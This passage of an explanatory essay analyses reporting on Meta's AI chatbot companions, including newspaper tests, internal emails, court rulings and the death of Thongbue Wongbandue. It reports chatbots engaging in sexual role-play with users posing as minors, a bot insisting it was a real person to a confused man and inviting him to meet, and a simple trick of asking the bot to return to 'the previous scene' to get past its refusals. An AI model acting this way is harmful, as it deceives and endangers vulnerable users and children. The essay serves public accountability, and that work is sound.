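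### The Journal's tests

The newspaper heard about these concerns from people inside Meta and began its own tests in January 2025. Over several months, its reporters held hundreds of conversations with Meta AI and user-made companions, posing as users of different ages. They used some Instagram accounts registered to 13-year-olds and began some conversations by giving an age and a school grade.

The Journal found that both kinds of chatbot would engage in sexual role-play with users who presented themselves as minors, and would sometimes escalate it. Some user-made companions posed as minors and engaged in sexual role-play with adults. The chatbots did this even when speaking in celebrity voices. Meta had signed deals worth up to seven figures to use the voices of actors including Judi Dench, Kristen Bell and John Cena. It had assured the actors that it would keep their voices out of sexually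 explicit conversations, according to people familiar with the matter.

Meta AI often refused requests or tried to change the subject, for example by suggesting that the user build a snowman. Testers could regularly get round this by asking the bot to go back to the previous scene, a trick that takes no technical skill and would occur to most teenagers.

One user-made chatbot companion, posing as a high-school student, told a reporter in Oakland that it lived there too and suggested they meet at a real café within six blocks of him. In August 2025, Horwitz reported on Thongbue Wongbandue, who died after setting out to meet a Meta chatbot.

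Meta called the tests manipulative and unrepresentative. A spokesman said the use described was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". Fortune (2025) noted that Meta did not deny that its products had behaved this way. The spokesman also referred to people who wanted to "spend hours manipulating our products", but a Meta employee had written in an internal note that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts", even after a user claimed to be 13.

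Meta nevertheless changed its products after seeing the findings. It gave accounts registered to teenagers a separate version of Meta AI that refused to go beyond kissing, and it sharply limited explicit audio in the celebrity voices. Some user-made bots that had claimed to be under 18 began calling themselves "ageless", though not consistently.

These safeguards depended on the age given at registration, so a 14-year-old who had signed up as an adult would have got the adult version even after telling the chatbot their real age. In the days before publication, Meta AI still often allowed romantic scenarios with users who said during the conversation that they were underage. A sexualised schoolgirl persona that the newspaper had told Meta about in February was still available two months later.

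On the day of the podcast, attorneys general's offices from 28 states wrote to Meta's chief legal officer (South Carolina Attorney General, 2025). They asked whether Meta had removed guardrails to allow sexual or romantic role-play and whether it would end minors' access, and requested answers by 10 June. The letter shows that officials took the reporting seriously, but does not independently confirm it, because nearly all the letter's facts about the chatbots came from Horwitz's article.

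### How often it happened

Hundreds of test conversations are enough to show that the behaviour was possible and easy to reach. Meta's safety staff had run similar tests and reached many of the same conclusions. But the reporters were looking for failures, as security testers do, so their tests can't show how often real teenagers had such conversations. The article doesn't say what share of the test conversations turned sexual, and that share would not have applied to ordinary users. The closest it comes to a rate is reporting that the "vast majority" of the user-made companions it reviewed, which Meta had recommended as popular, would take part in sexual scenarios with adults.

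According to EMARKETER's *Meta's AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*, Meta said sexual content made up 0.02% of AI responses to users under 18 over 30 days, or one in 5,000. If that is right, sexual role-play was a tiny part of what teenagers did with Meta's chatbots.

Like prevalence, however, this is a share of content, not of people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 teenagers each receive 100 responses in a month, and 2,000 of those 10 million responses are sexual. If the 2,000 come in long conversations with 20 sexual responses, each with a different teenager, 100 teenagers are affected, or 0.1%. If each response goes to a different teenager, 2,000 are affected, or 2%. The first case affects fewer teenagers but is probably worse for each of them.

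If Meta counted by registered age, the figure may also leave out children who had registered as adults. The new safeguards would miss these children too. A sample of conversations in which users mentioned being under 18, whatever their registered age, would have been more informative.

### The New Mexico emails

Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, sued Meta over child safety in December 2023, shortly before the company released its AI companions. The case did not originally concern chatbots, but Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reported that Torrez won a ruling on 7 November 2025 to include Meta's chatbot records. Meta had objected that producing them so close to the trial was "entirely infeasible".

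Some of the records became public on 26 January 2026. Horwitz, by then at Reuters, wrote about them in *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). This time he could name some of the people involved because the state had obtained their emails from Meta through legal discovery.

In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to market romantic AIs with under-18 personas to adults. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to stop adults from creating them. Nick Clegg also thought Meta's approach was unwise. He feared that sexual interaction could become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for". His concern was about future use, so it doesn't contradict Meta's 0.02% figure.

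The evidence for Zuckerberg's position comes from other people's messages. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024, he wanted the company to be "less restrictive than proposed", to let adults have "racier conversation on topics like sex", and to present the policy in terms of choice and "non-censorship". In March, two employees discussed "Romance AI chatbots" that Meta would allow for users under 18. They wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls. One said staff had "pushed hard" for a way to turn the AI off, but the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision".

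These messages support the main part of Horwitz's account, that Zuckerberg was personally involved in the rules and wanted them looser than his staff had proposed, and that people responsible for child safety had objected. They are also better evidence than recollections given to a reporter a year later, because employees wrote them to colleagues at the time. But Reuters found nothing written by Zuckerberg in the filing's documents. The claim about parental controls is secondhand, like the Defcon story, because it relies on what managers said he had decided. The messages Horwitz described start in January 2024, too late to confirm that earlier complaint, and none of them mentions Snapchat or TikTok.

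In a February 2024 message, an employee whose name the public version conceals said Zuckerberg believed that Meta should block explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers, and that adults should not be able to use under-18 personas for romance. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone relied on this message when he accused the state of "cherry-picking documents". His point is fair, because someone who had only heard the podcast might think Zuckerberg had wanted no limits at all.

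Eleven months after that message, however, Meta AI was engaging in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, the youngest users Meta allows. In April 2025 Meta was still letting adults engage in romantic role-play with bots that described themselves as high-school students, and product leaders told safety staff they were comfortable with the balance. If Zuckerberg gave the instructions Stone described, Meta failed to carry them out for more than a year. He may also have changed his mind, or the employee may have misreported him.

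Part of the answer may be that Meta tried to allow teenagers romance while forbidding explicit content. In the Journal's tests, the bots moved quickly from a romantic scene to a sexual one, so allowing romance probably made the ban on explicit content much harder to enforce. Meta's Content Risk Standards, its internal guidelines on acceptable chatbot answers, also allowed romantic conversation with children, so the permission was not one product team's mistake.

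Meta later adopted much of what its safety staff had wanted. It announced parental controls in October 2025, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to AI characters until the new version was ready, according to a company representative cited in Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. The suspension came almost two years after the employees' exchange about parental controls.

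### The New Mexico judgment

The case went to trial in February 2026. A jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed a $375 million penalty. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the public nuisance claim without a jury and ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for young people's mental health treatment. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) presents the outcome, $942 million in total, as the first time a social media company has been held accountable for products that endanger children. Most of the case concerned Instagram and Facebook, so the sums are weak evidence of what the jury or the judge thought of the chatbots.

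Judge Biedscheid briefly discussed chatbots in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued on 6 August. Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, had testified that both adults and adolescents could misuse Meta's chatbots to create sexualised interactions, and described the dangers for users under 18. The judge noted that Meta's arguments were inconsistent, because it had spent much of the trial explaining that teenagers constantly evade its age checks and safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that people were not using the chatbots as instructed.

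He concluded that such misuse was "reasonably expected". This is a good reply to much of Meta's complaint about the newspaper's tests, because a company can foresee that some teenagers, even if very few, will try to get a chatbot to talk about sex, and can test for that before release. He did not discuss in this passage who at Meta chose the rules, so his judgment adds little to Horwitz's account of Zuckerberg's part in them.

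The order requires Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. Meta must also stop adults in the state from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor. The second requirement closely resembles what Zuckerberg was said to want in February 2024. The first is stricter, since it covers older teenagers and prohibits romance even when nothing explicit is said. The obligations last five years, a period that pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

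## Interviews after the Reuters chatbot stories: the risks of AI companions

Horwitz continued reporting on Meta's chatbots after he left the Journal. On 14 August 2025, less than two months after joining Reuters, he published two articles about Meta's AI companions. One was about a man who died on his way to meet a chatbot, and the other disclosed the rules Meta used to train its bots. The Pulitzer Prizes reprint both articles. Hendrix (2025) interviewed him the same day for Tech Policy Press in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*.

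He then spoke to Ruby Jones on the Australian podcast 7am. InDaily's *How a grandfather died after a flirty Meta AI chatbot’s invite* (2025) dates that episode to 25 August, and 7am's *‘Meta AI killed my relative’* (2026) is a repeat from the following January.

### Wongbandue's death

Thongbue Wongbandue, known as Bue, was a 76-year-old former chef in Piscataway, New Jersey. He had a stroke on his 68th birthday, and by early 2025 he was getting lost in his own neighbourhood. On 25 March he packed a suitcase to visit a friend in New York whom he would not name. His family spent the day trying to stop him. They hid his phone and called the police, who said the most they could do was persuade him to carry a tracking device. That evening he set off for the station at a jog, fell near a car park and injured his head and neck. He died on 28 March after three days on life support.

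The friend was "Big sis Billie", a chatbot on Facebook Messenger. Meta had launched Billie in 2023 as an older-sister character with the likeness of the model Kendall Jenner. It dropped its celebrity characters within a year but kept a variant of Billie. Wongbandue's first message was the letter "T". The bot soon began flirting with him, although he never asked for romance. He wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused, and he repeatedly asked whether the bot was real. The bot assured him that it was, and gave him a street address and a door code.

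In both interviews Horwitz said the bot suggested meeting, but his own article shows that both of them did. Wongbandue at first took Billie for his sister and told it to visit him in the United States. When the bot said its feelings were more than sisterly, he replied that they should meet first. It offered to come to New Jersey that weekend, he said he would rather go to New York, and it gave him an address. So the worst thing the bot did was probably to insist that it was real when he kept asking. His daughter Julie thought an honest answer would probably have put him off the trip, but that is uncertain, since he had resisted a whole day of his family's arguments.

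Horwitz was careful about the cause of death. The bot gave Wongbandue a reason to go out, and the fall killed him. Horwitz told Hendrix that the death "unquestionably" involved a lot of bad luck. The 7am title, which comes from a relative's email to Horwitz, is stronger than anything he said. Meta declined to comment on the death.

### The Content Risk Standards

Meta's staff and contractors used its Content Risk Standards, a document of more than 200 pages, to decide which chatbot answers were acceptable when building and training the company's models. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it.

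The standards set a minimum, so acceptable answers did not have to be "ideal or even preferable". Horwitz told Hendrix that if an answer was acceptable, Meta would not change the model because of it. A passage allowing a behaviour therefore meant that trainers had no reason to stop it, though it did not instruct the bots to do it.

One such passage allowed bots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", and gave examples. The standards prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta AI could not give definitive medical advice using words such as "I recommend", but a bot could tell someone that healing crystals were the usual treatment for advanced colon cancer, because no policy required information to be accurate. The standards also banned hate speech but allowed a bot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white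 people.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it in early August, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. Spokesman Andy Stone called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said those policies already prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors. He admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta kept the provisions on false information and on romance with adults, and declined to give Reuters the revised version.

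Horwitz was unimpressed by the claim of a mistake. He said on 7am that the people training the models were using this document, so whether it had ever been official policy "might be something of an academic distinction". He is right about the product. It is harder to say whether senior staff meant to allow the answer, because people who approve 200 pages may not read every example. But the passage included a written explanation of why the answer was acceptable, and it fits the New Mexico emails about romance chatbots for under-18s.

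Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, called the document's contents "grim". He also said that documents like this are some of the best available descriptions of how AI systems can be expected to behave, and wished AI companies were more open about such decisions.

### Design or accident

When Jones asked why a chatbot would behave as Billie had, Horwitz said that it "wasn't a glitch" and that Meta had built it to behave that way.

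The evidence is good, at least for the flirting. Employees told Horwitz that Meta had intentionally designed its basic chatbot to be capable of romance. Four months after Wongbandue's death, a Reuters reporter tried Billie and other Meta characters and found that they routinely offered themselves as love interests unless the user firmly rebuffed them. They also often suggested meeting in person and said they were real. Billie proposed a date at an actual rooftop bar in Manhattan.

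The evidence that Meta wanted this behavior is weaker for the chatbot's claim to be human and its invitations to meet. The standards restricted neither, which shows that Meta failed to forbid them but not that it wanted them. A model playing a person will often claim to be one unless somebody trains it not to. Horwitz went beyond what his documents show when he said on 7am that the character was "simply doing what it was told". His description of Billie in the same interview sounds more like neglect than design. He called it an almost "vestigial" product and said he did not understand why Meta had revived it, and wasn't sure that everyone at Meta did either.

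Horwitz also repeated on 7am that Zuckerberg had found the earlier chatbots too boring. The evidence of Zuckerberg's role is mostly secondhand, as Daring Fireball's *Meta’s Response to Reuters Report on ‘Romance AI Chatbots’ for Teenagers* (2026) acknowledged. The post added that Meta had still shipped the chatbots for teenagers to use, and Horwitz's argument about design depends only on that.

### Who answers for a chatbot's words

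Social media companies have long defended themselves by saying they only host what other people write, and US law has generally protected them on that basis since 1996. Horwitz told Hendrix that a company could not call itself "just a platform" when its own chatbot had produced the words. He said it was also hard to call the result a mistake when the company's policy, safety, legal and ethics staff had written guidelines that seemed to approve it.

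Billie is the best case for this argument, because Meta created both the model and the persona. Users create most of the other companions by customising a Meta template, so they share some of the responsibility, although Meta's model still writes the replies. Hendrix mentioned that some civil society groups argue that a chatbot's output can be a form of human expression, and that users may have a right to receive it. Horwitz did not expect easy answers. He had quoted the Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek on the difference between hosting troubling material and producing it, and she had agreed to speak only if he acknowledged that nobody had worked this out.

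Meta already had different rules for its users and its chatbots. The rules were stricter for chatbots where a celebrity might object. Horwitz was fairly sure that a user could post a fan picture of Taylor Swift with "enormous breasts", but Meta AI had to refuse to make one. The chatbot rules were more lenient when the other party was a child. Horwitz was confident that a user would have broken Meta's rules by talking to a child in the way the standards allowed a bot to.

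Courts have since found that a company can be liable for how it designs its service. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing apps that harmed children and awarded $6 million, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). A New Mexico judge found that Meta had used endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications to keep teenagers on its platforms longer. Both companies said they would appeal the Los Angeles verdict, and Meta said it would also appeal the New Mexico ruling. If such judgments survive appeal, courts could also treat a chatbot's flirtatious persona as a design feature, and it would matter less who legally authored each message.

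### Friends in the inbox

Horwitz thought the placement of Meta's companions mattered as much as what they said. Someone who wants a companion from Replika or Character.AI has to download an app and open an account. Meta's companions appear in the same inbox as messages from friends, and on 7am Horwitz said they looked "exactly like your real friends".

Wongbandue's inbox is an example. Facebook was his main social outlet outside his family, and he often stayed up late writing to friends in Thailand. Billie's messages appeared just above theirs, with a blue tick that Meta uses to mark authentic profiles and the letters "AI" in smaller type. But the inbox can't fully explain people's attachment to bots. A mother in Florida was already suing Character.AI, a standalone service, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son.

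People need little encouragement to treat a machine as a person. Horwitz's favourite comparison was the pet rock, which sold because people will grow fond of a stone with googly eyes. He had noticed researchers who study AI companions calling them "he" or "she". He also told Hendrix that the bots were better at texting than most people.

Horwitz argued that Wongbandue was unlikely to be the only victim because Meta has so many users. If a company gives a product to 3 billion people, he said, "that's a lot of monkeys and a lot of typewriters", and some tragedies will follow. A harm that affected one user in 10 million would affect 300 of them. But the same calculation applies to any product used on that scale, including safe ones, and Horwitz had no estimate of the actual rate. His argument is most useful for judging precautions, because even a very rare harm is worth preventing if the only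 change needed is for the chatbot to disclose that it is a bot.

Horwitz said on 7am that scientists "just do not have the data" to say how companions will affect people's relationships or sense of reality in the long term. That was a fair description, although researchers had begun to study the question. In March 2025 researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reported on a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT. Those who used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and socialised less. But participants had largely chosen how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. ChatGPT is also a general assistant, and four weeks is a short time for studying relationships.

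Use of AI companions has spread faster than research on them. In a letter to Meta after the Reuters stories, Senator Edward Markey cited a survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, that found 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion. The figure covers all companies' companions and includes teenagers who had tried one only once, so it is weak evidence about dependence.

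### How companions make money

Horwitz explained Meta's commercial motive on 7am by saying that engagement was the currency of social media, that it led to advertising, and that people who talked a lot to bots would spend longer on the product. But he told Hendrix that it was "still unclear to me" how companions would make a great deal of money. Both can be true, because a company used to maximising engagement may do so before it knows how a new product will make money.

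Horwitz also told Hendrix that companies were rushing to find other uses for AI because coding assistants, though clearly valuable, did not justify what the industry had invested. Zuckerberg had already identified one such use. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025, he said that most people had far fewer friends than they would like.

Romance is an effective way to keep people in a conversation. Horwitz called declarations of love "very high value words" that keep users coming back. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, told him that the best way to sustain usage was to prey on people's desire "to be seen, to be validated, to be affirmed".

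Horwitz told 7am that there were no ads on the bots yet. Soon afterwards, on 1 October, Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December it would use people's interactions with its AI features to personalise content and ads across its platforms. *Meta to use AI chats to personalize content and ads from December* (Reuters, 2025) reported that people who used Meta AI would not be able to opt out. *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) found that Instagram's privacy policy changed on 16 December, and that the new wording also covers personalised ads within Meta's AI products themselves. Horwitz's remark was therefore out of date by the time 7am repeated the interview in January.

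This makes his explanation on 7am more convincing, because a long conversation now gives Meta information as well as the user's time. One expert told Fortune (2025) that the change probably added to the company's financial incentive to keep people chatting. But the advertising plan is poor evidence of why Meta loosened its rules in 2023, since the company announced it two years later. It also doesn't show whether companions will ever earn enough to justify their cost.

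### Remedies

Jones suggested that stopping companies from making such chatbots was probably impossible, and asked what might reduce the harm. Horwitz said he was not "in any way hostile" to companions. He had little objection to someone downloading an app, building an AI girlfriend and paying a subscription. He was much more doubtful about adding artificial people to a social network whose hold on reality was already "tenuous".

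Horwitz offered two modest remedies from experts. Bots should not claim to be real people when a user seems confused, and they should not suggest meeting in real life. Neither rule would take much away from ordinary users. The first requires the system to detect confusion, but Wongbandue had said outright that he was confused.

New York and Maine had already passed laws requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human. New York's law requires a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. Wongbandue's conversation began with a notice that AI had generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The transcript is about a thousand words long, so a reminder every three hours might never have appeared. A truthful reply to "are you real?" would have reached him when he was wondering, so Horwitz's version is the better safeguard in this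 case.

It would do less for people who know they are talking to software and become dependent on it anyway. The Rithm Project, a nonprofit where Lee now works, also warns in its guidelines for children's chatbots against bots that claim a special connection with the user or initiate sexualised conversation.

Horwitz told Hendrix that he had no "strong sense of what the rules should be", but that having no rules was very uncomfortable. He expected companies to launch more products, people to form relationships with them, and society to decide only afterwards which of those relationships were healthy.

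### The official response

Politicians reacted within a day. On 15 August, in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Senator Josh Hawley (2025) told Zuckerberg to preserve all relevant records and produce documents for a congressional investigation. He complained that Meta had retracted the rules only after they came to light. On the podcast *7am*, Horwitz called the investigation "moderately big" and warned that the United States had often investigated social media but rarely regulated it.

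In September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Meta and Instagram, to provide information about their companion chatbots. The agency asked how the companies tested for harm to children and how they made money from engagement, the question Horwitz had been unable to answer. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. In October California passed a companion chatbot law with disclosure rules and extra protection for minors. Meta had earlier supported a federal bill, which failed in Congress, that would have stopped states from regulating AI.

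Meta's own changes mostly applied to teenagers. The Decoder (2025) reported that the company would block its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers and limit these users to characters focused on education and creativity. They would not be able to use personas such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl". Meta spokesperson Stephanie Otway admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and described the new measures as "interim changes". Meta went further in January 2026 by suspending teenagers' access.

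None of this would have applied to Wongbandue. Within days of the stories, Robert Mahari of Stanford's Codex Center worried in Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) that policymakers would put too much emphasis on age limits. He said the people vulnerable to a companion with no needs of its own might include anyone who is lonely.
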